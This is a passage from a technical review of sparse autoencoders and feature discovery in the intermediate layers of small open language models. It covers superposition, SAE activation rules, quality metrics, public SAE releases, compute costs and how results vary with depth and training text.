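# Feature discovery in the intermediate layers of small open language models

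## Small open models, intermediate layers and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern this calculation, but nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. Feature discovery is the attempt to find out which properties of the text a trained model represents, and where in the network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with reverse-engineering neural networks.

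Much of this work uses small open models, which have roughly 70 million to 3 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Researchers most often study the intermediate layers, from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that breaks each of the model's internal vectors into a small number of recurring parts. Companies' flagship models are far larger, so the value of this work depends partly on how much of it also applies to them.

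### One token through Llama-3.2-1B

Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta released in September 2024, is a typical 1B-class model, meaning it has about 1 to 2 billion parameters. It has 1.23 billion, according to Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which is a stack of similar layers. Each of its 16 layers has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, known as the MLP.

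When the model processes the text "The capital of France is", it looks up the last token in a table of 128,256 rows, one for each entry in its vocabulary. The token's row, a vector of 2,048 numbers, is the start of its residual stream. In the first layer, the attention sublayer compares the token with those before it and brings in information from some of them. Its 32 heads do this in parallel, each with vectors of 64 numbers, and one head might bring in something about "France". The sublayer then adds its output, again 2,048 numbers, to the stream. The MLP sublayer works on this token alone. It expands the vector to 8,192 hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, compresses the result back to 2,048 numbers and adds that to the stream too. Fifteen more layers repeat the procedure. Finally, the model compares the resulting vector with every row of the original table to score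 each possible next token, and "Paris" should score high.

No layer overwrites the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after layer 8 is

h₈ = e + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₈ + m₈)

where e is the row from the table and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP sublayers. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

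Interpretability researchers usually number layers from zero, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) do in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B is therefore the ninth of 16, and "the residual stream at layer 8" normally means h₈, the vector after that layer has added its attention and MLP outputs, 56% of the way through the network. An SAE can instead work on the layer's attention output or MLP output, which are different vectors. Software that stores the embedding as entry 0 of its list of states shifts every number by one, so h₈ is entry 9. Any such vector, for one token at one place in the network, is called an activation.

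### Features, neurons and superposition

By the end of layer 8, nine MLP sublayers with a total of 73,728 neurons have added their outputs to the residual stream, a vector of only 2,048 numbers. Rotating the whole space, and the weights to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual numbers have no special status. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream and ignore its coordinates.

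The working assumption is that a model represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction, and that the distance an activation extends along the direction gives the feature's strength. An activation with several features present is then a weighted sum of their directions:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Defining a feature is harder. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Under that definition, anyone who identifies a feature in a small model is also making a prediction about larger ones.

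A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, where a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular and 1 means they are the same. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, in which an active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

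Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, called polysemantic, are hard to interpret individually. One explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must take part in several features.

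Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity in the training objective. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

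There is less direct evidence for superposition in language models than the hypothesis's popularity suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a study of the Pythia family of open models. In that study, early-layer neurons responded to a compound word and also to unrelated word sequences, while the summed activations of three such neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. This pattern fits superposition, but the study did not test whether features outnumber neurons.

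### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to separate the features packed together in a model's activations. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one layer and site, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. McDougall and colleagues call these entries latents and reserve "feature" for whatever the model itself represents, since a latent may not match a feature.

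The calculation has three steps. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E and adds a bias b, which gives one number per latent, its pre-activation. An activation rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the surviving latents, each in proportion to its value, together with a constant vector c:

z = Ex + b  
f = σ(z)  
x̂ = Df + c

Column i of the matrix D is the direction dᵢ of latent i, and x̂ is the reconstruction. For Llama-3.2-1B, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would be eight times as wide as the residual stream. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss that always includes the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². SAEs differ mainly in how they keep f sparse.

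**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The original recipe, which Bricken and colleagues used, replaces negative pre-activations with zero and charges for the total size of the rest:

fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)  
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The coefficient λ controls how heavily the loss penalises active latents. Training could lower this penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to compensate, so researchers usually fix each dᵢ at length one. Even with this constraint, the penalty depends on how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates, so it biases the values of fᵢ downwards.

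*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a **TopK** activation, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets all others to zero. Because k fixes the sparsity, the main loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, meaning that they stopped firing during training and wasted capacity. With matching initial weights for the encoder and decoder and an extra loss term for dead latents, only 7% were dead in the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

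**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold θᵢ and replaced the L1 penalty with a count of active latents, written ‖f‖₀:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0  
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

A count changes in jumps, so a single example gives no slope for adjusting the threshold. The average loss over many examples does have a slope, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate from the pre-activations just above or below θᵢ. At layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as faithful as TopK's at the same sparsity. McDougall and colleagues have since used the rule for a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, as have He, Wang and colleagues (2026) for Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

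None of these losses includes a term for whether a direction is meaningful or whether the model uses it. The losses favor reconstructing activations accurately from a few directions at a time, and researchers hope that this sparsity leads to the model's own features.

### A dictionary of three latents

An arrangement from Shi and colleagues is small enough to work by hand. The activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

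d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the model's true features lie along these same directions. Let the encoder use them too, so that zᵢ is the dot product of x with dᵢ, and set the biases to zero.

| Features present | Activation x | Pre-activations z | ReLU | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
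| None, only a stray disturbance | (0.1, 0) | 0.1, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 1 | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, every rule recovers it perfectly, even though three features share two dimensions, because the interference is negative and the rule removes it. A stray disturbance of 0.1 activates latent 1 under both ReLU and TopK, since TopK keeps the largest value however small it is. JumpReLU's threshold filters out the disturbance.

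In the third row, feature 2 is present but latent 2 stays at zero, and the value for feature 1 is too low. A slower search would find the correct strengths, 2 and 1, because no other combination fits the activation while leaving at least one latent at zero. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder because they were concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. In the last row, the three features cancel, so no method could distinguish that input from one with no features.

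The same dictionary shows the L1 bias. For x = (2, 0), the loss when latent 1 takes the value f is (2 − f)² + λf. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.80 at the correct value of 2 and 0.76 at 1.8, so training settles on 1.8. A penalty on the number of active latents adds 0.4 at either value, so the loss is lowest at 2.

### Four measures of a dictionary

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs indirectly. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Four metrics are common in the literature.

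L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. He et al., for example, trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, with target L0s of 80 and 160. A low L0 makes a description short, but it doesn't establish how many features the model actually used. Work reviewed by Shi et al. suggests that setting L0 too low makes latents blend correlated features, and that setting it too high allows other spurious mixtures.

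Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The measure weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, which may not match how much that direction affects the model's output. Good reconstruction from few latents also doesn't guarantee that the latents reveal structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce each activation with a single latent and reveal nothing.

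Loss increase measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and let the remaining layers run. Explained variance and loss increase do not always change together. He and colleagues found that, averaged over the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, raising the L0 target from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

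Some papers rescale the result as a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% is the model's loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the activation damages the model so much that even poor reconstructions score well. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The loss increase is also an average over ordinary text, so even a small one doesn't show which abilities were lost with the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

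The automatic interpretability score measures how well an explanation predicts when a single latent fires. In the version that McDougall and colleagues use, a language model reads passages on which the latent fires and others on which it does not, and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to pick out, from a shuffled list, the passages that activate the latent. The score does not measure whether the model under study uses the latent. The explanation may also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop"; under an earlier scoring method, an explanation covering every "stop" scored well.

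### Transcoders, probes and steering

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation and not, like an SAE's, the activations at a single point in the model.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations from a layer to detect a property they chose beforehand, such as whether a text is French. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer. Failure is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss a feature that a nonlinear probe detects well.

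Steering means adding a scaled direction to the model's activations, x + αdᵢ, to see whether the output changes as the direction's label suggests. With an SAE, one raises or lowers a latent's value, decodes the result and replaces the model's original activation with it (Hussein, Raval et al., 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*).

### Three questions about a latent

Suppose an SAE at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B does well on all four measures and has a latent that fires on legal language. That latent may still not be a real feature of the model. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that the activations carry some information about a property. Higher levels require that the method recover the actual direction, that the reconstruction preserve the model's behaviour, and that changing the feature alter behaviour through the supposed route.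 The highest level requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to, which is much more than a readable label and a small loss increase provide.

The residual stream is a running sum, so a direction that layer 2 added may still be present at layer 8, and an SAE there will find it. Finding a latent at layer 8 therefore isn't enough to determine which layer computed it or which later layer uses it. That requires comparisons between layers, or experiments that change only one layer.

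A dictionary from a small model is unlikely to be a complete list of a larger model's features. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents. Finding the same latent in a small and a large model can also be misleading if the two are related by training. Meta used the outputs of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as training targets for Llama-3.2-1B, so the 1B model may have inherited a latent that it shares with the 8B model. If so, the match is weaker evidence about models without that shared history.

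## Which models and layers researchers choose, and what it costs

### From Pythia-70M to Gemma 2 2B

Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a probe, so many researchers use SAEs that others have released. The available releases therefore influence which models and layers people study. Until mid-2024, the only complete releases were for very small models.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists the early releases of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of every layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, appears most often in the list. One group released SAEs for its attention outputs, another released transcoders for its MLPs, and Gao and colleagues covered every layer and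 sublayer. Releases for larger models covered a smaller share of the layers. For the 32-layer Mistral 7B, one group trained on layers 8, 16 and 24, and another only on the middle of the network.

For the largest models, researchers usually trained on a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues say the cost of training limits more ambitious work, and a team that can train on only one layer has to guess which has the most useful features. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they wanted one late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet used the middle layer, which the team expected to hold abstract features. Neither team had dictionaries for its model's other layers to check its guess against.

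Some researchers who study small models avoid the last layers. When He and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, they excluded the last fifth of the network because a direction there might only suppress the words of a refusal at the output. They selected layer 18 of 28.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 9B and the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to make circuit analysis possible, which traces how features in one layer produce features in later ones and so requires SAEs at more than one layer. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. The available widths differ by layer. For the 2B model, the team trained SAEs with about a million latents only at layers 5, 12 and 19, and the full range of widths from 16,384 to 524,288 only at layer 12. Anyone who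 wants to compare a series of widths with these SAEs has to work at layer 12, whether or not it is the best layer for finding the features in question.

### The current collections

McDougall and colleagues extended this coverage to the Gemma 3 family, which runs from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has transcoders and three kinds of SAE, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers in each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a larger selection, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. In the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, these are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22, three of which are intermediate.

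Two details in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* affect comparisons between these SAEs. The announcement gives L0 as ranges: 10 to 20 for "small", 30 to 60 for "medium" and 90 to 150 for "big". Two SAEs with the same label can therefore differ in L0 by up to a factor of two. The team also used a version of Matryoshka training, which trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own. This is meant to keep wide dictionaries from splitting broad features into many narrow latents.

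The 270M and 1B models also have cross-layer transcoders. An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP, but a latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that several layers build up together therefore needs only one latent. This design requires separate decoder weights for each pair of input and output layers. A 26-layer model has 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 such pairs, while the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B has 1,953, each with longer vectors. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive latents, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. All five model sizes have a less resource-intensive alternative, a crosscoder, which spans only the four selected layers.

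On one prompt given to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B (a version trained further to follow requests), cross-layer transcoders accounted for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction with fewer latents than single-layer transcoders. The collection has no cross-layer transcoders for the larger Gemma 3 models, which is a practical reason to work on a 1B-class model.

Two teams at Alibaba have trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B. He and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version and covered the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer. When they published, they promised to release the weights in the coming months. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the company's Qwen team, covers the residual stream of the base versions (before instruction tuning) of Qwen3-1.7B and the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B. Each of its SAEs has about 32,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active. The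 *Qwen-Scope* release table numbers the layers of Qwen3-1.7B from 1 to 28, whereas He and colleagues start from 0, so "layer 14" can refer to two different layers.

Llama-3.2-1B has two smaller releases, both for the instruction-tuned version. Aquinlabs' *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* has one SAE for each of the 16 layers, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token. qresearch's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-SAE-l9* has a single SAE for layer 9, with an L0 of 63. Neither model card gives an explained variance or a loss increase, so users have to measure quality themselves. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents and their explanations, lists Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-0.8B and the older Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, but not Llama-3.2-1B.

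### How the cost grows with the model

The size of a collection is easy to calculate. If the residual stream has width d and the dictionary is r times as wide, the encoder and decoder each have rd² weights. Leaving out the small bias vectors, one SAE for each of L layers requires

total weights = 2rd²L

For an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, d is 2,048 and r is 16, which gives 134 million weights. Sixteen of these SAEs have 2.15 billion weights, about 1.7 times as many as the model. At four bytes per weight, they take up 8.0 GiB, close to the 8.1 GiB that Aquinlabs reports for its package. The table compares them with SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter model that has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

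| | Llama-3.2-1B | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE, 16-fold expansion | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Weights per SAE | 134 million | 2.15 billion |
| Weights for all layers | 2.15 billion | 172 billion |
| Storage for all SAEs, 4 bytes per weight | 8 GiB | 640 GiB |
| Activations from 1 billion tokens, one layer | 7.5 TiB | 30 TiB |

A single SAE for the 70B model is as large as the whole set for the 1B model, and the full set, with one SAE per layer, is 80 times as large. The 70B model is four times as wide, which multiplies the weights in each SAE by 16, and it has five times as many layers. Relative to the model, the set grows much less, from about 1.7 to 2.5 times the model's parameter count. The advantage of a small model is therefore mostly that the work is more likely to fit on the available hardware.

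Training an SAE takes more memory than storing it. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. Together with the weight and its gradient, that makes four numbers of four bytes each, or 16 bytes per weight. Training one SAE for Llama-3.2-1B therefore takes about 2.1 GB, and the model itself takes about 2.5 GB at two bytes per parameter. Both fit easily on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. One SAE for the 70B model would need 34 GB, and the model another 140 GB.

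Activations add to the expense, because a team must either rerun the language model for every SAE it trains or save the activations to disk. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes, or more than 20 million gigabytes, because they wanted to train many SAEs with different settings on the same data. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Generating activations during training is better for a team that already knows the right settings or has little disk space. In total, *Gemma Scope* used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3.

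### Reported hardware and training times

Individuals and university groups have trained dictionaries for small models with far less compute. qresearch used one RTX 3090 for its layer-9 SAE. For the release *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, the independent developer juiceb0xc0de trained SAEs for all 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B on one RTX 6000 Ada card in about three hours, or between six and seven minutes per layer for 32,768 latents. The model card does not give a token count. According to the card, renaming the repository during the run caused a faulty restart, which left the layer-17 SAE outside the expected quality range.

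In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Partially Interpretable Features in Italian Small Language Models*, Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents for every layer of Minerva-1B, a 16-layer Italian model, on 6 billion tokens. Training took 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Explaining and scoring a sample of latents took only another three hours because they used a compressed 8-billion-parameter model.

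Among corporate teams, He and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20-3e cards but do not report how long training took. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 latents. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day, excluding the time needed to generate the activations. Many groups could therefore train a single dictionary. Most of the computing for the large collections comes from repeating the training for every layer, site, width and sparsity level.

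### How quality changes with depth

He and colleagues found that reconstruction quality for the residual stream and MLP outputs of Qwen3-1.7B fell and then recovered with depth. In the first two layers, the model predicted text nearly as well from reconstructions as from its own activations. Predictions became markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, then gradually improved from layer 5 to layer 27. The researchers suggest that early layers encode simple local features, that layers 2 to 4 mix features heavily, and that later representations are more stable, but they did not test this explanation. Part of the later improvement may have a simpler cause, since an error at layer 3 passes through 24 more layers and an error at layer 25 passes through only two, although this would not explain the good results in the first two layers.

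Explained variance can show almost the opposite pattern. In Qwen3-0.6B, juiceb0xc0de reports values of only 0.70 and 0.74 for layers 0 and 1, but between 0.989 and 0.996 for layers 2 to 7. These values come from a different model and different SAEs, so they do not contradict the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Outliers may also have affected them. *Qwen-Scope* had to filter out activations with extremely large norms, which were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text.

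A few unusually long activations can dominate explained variance. If the first activation in every passage of 1,024 tokens is 100 times as long as the others, its squared length is 10,000 times as great, so it contributes nearly ten times as much variance as the other 1,023 combined. An SAE that reconstructs this one activation perfectly and captures only 70% of the variation elsewhere would still have an explained variance of about 0.97. The model card for Qwen3-0.6B warns against comparing its values with those of other model families without first checking for outliers.

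How well SAEs preserve a model's predictions also depends on the site, but the ranking of sites differs between Gemma and Qwen. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss more than doing so for an attention or MLP output, and McDougall and colleagues found the same for Gemma 3. This is probably because one sublayer's output is only a small part of the residual stream. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs for the attention output preserved predictions worst, and those with 65,000 latents were less stable than those with 16,000. The attention SAEs for the two families reconstruct different vectors, since the Gemma SAEs take the outputs of the attention heads before the sublayer's last matrix multiplication and the Qwen SAEs take the result after it.

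For Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 and a wider dictionary both improved reconstruction and had no significant effect on automatic interpretability scores. At the four selected layers, latents that fired often scored slightly lower than those that fired rarely. The team had added a penalty for frequent firing, which let them eliminate latents active on more than 10% of tokens. These results suggest that a researcher using Gemma 3 1B can choose a larger dictionary with little loss of interpretability, at least as measured by the automatic score.

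Bondielli and colleagues ran 20 million tokens of Italian Wikipedia through Minerva-1B and recorded which latents fired at an early, a middle and a late layer (2, 8 and 14).

| Minerva-1B, 16 layers | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that fired at least once | 72.0% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| Latents strongly tied to a single token | 12.4% | 0.55% | 0.47% |

The second row supports the common reason for avoiding the first layers. At layer 2, many latents responded to a single token, such as "letto", which means both "bed" and "read" in Italian. Latents at layer 14 included one for the idea of competition. Layer 8 had the largest share of live latents, but Bondielli and colleagues found its explanations more confusing and less interesting than those for layers 2 and 14.

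The scores in this study were low. When asked which of five passages activated a latent, the scoring model was right 64% to 69% of the time on average with Italian instructions and 55% to 62% with English ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was more accurate with explanations for later layers. The compressed model that wrote the explanations often repeated itself in Italian, and in English it tended to describe the surrounding text instead of the tokens that activated the latent. The low scores may therefore be due to this model as much as to the dictionary.

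*Qwen-Scope* describes choosing a layer by testing it on the task at hand, in this case detecting toxic text. The team scored every latent by taking the share of toxic texts on which it fired and subtracting the share of clean ones. A latent that fires on 85% of toxic texts and 10% of clean texts would score 0.75. They then picked the layer with the highest-scoring latent. In both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, this was usually the best layer for detecting toxicity in new texts, or close to it. For English, the best results came from a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers. The method needs little labelled data. The full set had 4,000 texts per language, and a tenth of it preserved about 99% of the performance. However, the method selects a layer for one property, and a different property may be clearest in another layer.

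### How much training text, and what kind

The amount of training data for these dictionaries varies widely. HuggingAnalist used 100 million tokens for *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders*. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which includes Gemma 2 2B, used 750 million, and the larger collections used billions.

| Source | Model and layers | Tokens | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingAnalist | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct; 17, 18, 19 and 21 of 28 | 100 million | Mathematics, safety data, jailbreak prompts, educational web pages |
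| *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* | Gemma 2 2B and others | 750 million | The Pile, a large mixed collection |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B; all 28 | 5 billion | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |
| Bondielli and colleagues | Minerva-1B; all 16 | 6 billion | Italian web pages |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B; all 26 | 4 to 16 billion | Similar to the pretraining text of the first Gemma models |

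At the other extreme, one independent experiment on emotions in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B used an SAE trained at layer 13 of 26 on only 14,252 tokens. The tokens came from 24 short stories the model had written, two for each of 12 emotions, and the SAE was trained on them for 400 passes.

Finding rare features takes a lot of text. A feature that appears once in a million tokens will occur about 100 times in 100 million tokens and 5,000 times in 5 billion, but probably never in 14,252. Repeating the same text adds no new examples. Having so little text also makes accidental patterns hard to rule out. With two stories per emotion, a latent that fires only in the sad ones could be responding to sadness, to a character's name or to a hospital setting. The experiment's main finding, that the latents exclusive to each emotion did not overlap with those of any other, follows from the definition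 of "exclusive" and would hold for any dictionary.

A large training budget does not compensate for unsuitable training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat trained on the Pile. Earlier work had identified a single direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. These SAEs could not reconstruct that direction from a few interpretable latents, and the closest latent was coarse and worked less well for steering. An SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and contained more useful refusal latents. A researcher who had examined only the Pile SAEs might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

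Milder mismatches between an SAE's training text and its later use also affect results. A developer trained an SAE for the middle of Qwen3-1.7B on FineWeb-Edu, and steering with its latents produced formal, academic prose even where the theme did not call for it. FineWeb-Edu was also the training collection for He and colleagues. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs did better on mathematics problems than on most other kinds of text and worse on European Parliament transcripts. Bondielli and colleagues trained on web pages and tested on Wikipedia, and they suggest that the narrower range of the Wikipedia text may explain why so many latents never fired.

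The choice of training text also affects whether a dictionary can be reproduced. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) measures how many latents SAEs share when they differ only in their random starting weights. Latents were less consistent when the text was unlike the model's own training data. The paper proposes training on text that the model itself generates, which gave more consistent latents than instruction data but less consistent ones than ordinary web text. Web text is therefore a reasonable default for a base model, though the refusal case shows that it can be a poor choice for a chat model.

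Researchers face a related problem when they apply a base model's SAEs to its instruction-tuned version. This worked well for Gemma 2 9B, though, where Lieberum and colleagues found that the base model's SAEs increased the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the tuned model. McDougall and colleagues relied on the same similarity between base and tuned models for Gemma 3. They started from the base SAEs and continued training them on the tuned models' own responses to users' prompts.

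The transfer failed completely for a newer model, Gemma-4-E4B. According to *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, the base SAEs had explained variances of −1008, −268 and −69 at layers 7, 21 and 35. At layer 7, the squared error was about a thousand times the error from always guessing the average activation. A few activations with extremely large norms could produce such numbers. In Gemma 2, the fixed tokens that open a user's turn had activations with much larger norms than other tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues left those tokens out of training. In Gemma-4-E4B, continued training on the tuned model's activations raised explained variance to between 0.81 and 0.87 with about 100 latents active.

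## Measurements of what each layer represents

Researchers who study small models often pick a layer near the middle because they expect to find abstract features there. Several groups have looked for evidence of this by running text through a model and measuring, at every layer, how useful the activations are for other tasks, how widely they spread, and in how many independent ways they vary.

### Text embeddings from every layer

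An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, so software can sort, group or match texts by comparing their vectors. Developers usually take embeddings from a language model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared all the layers on 32 tasks from a standard test collection, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent, grouping forum posts by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. The models included transformers from the Pythia and Llama 3 families, BERT (an older transformer that reads text in both directions) and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

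In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, averaged 49.8% with its last layer and 53.3% with its best. For Mamba-130M, the averages were 46.9% and 50.9%.

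The last layer of Pythia-410M failed to come first in 96.6% of the tasks, which is weak evidence against it because it would lose about 96% of the time by chance if all 24 layers were equally good. The average scores are better evidence, although picking the best layer after seeing them exaggerates its lead. A replication in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) makes chance an unlikely explanation. In Pythia-410M and four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, average scores on 32 tasks peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through each network, and early and late layers did 10% to 20% worse.

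### Matrix-based entropy

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly a text's activations spread over different directions. The activations of the text's tokens form the rows of a matrix Z, and K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of K divide the total squared length of the activations among perpendicular directions. Each direction's share is

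pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

and the matrix-based entropy of order α is

S_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) × log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy, which is the version Skean and colleagues generally used:

S₁(Z) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Two sets of four eigenvalues show the range. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions.

| Eigenvalues | Shares | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Effective number of directions |
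|---|---|---|---|
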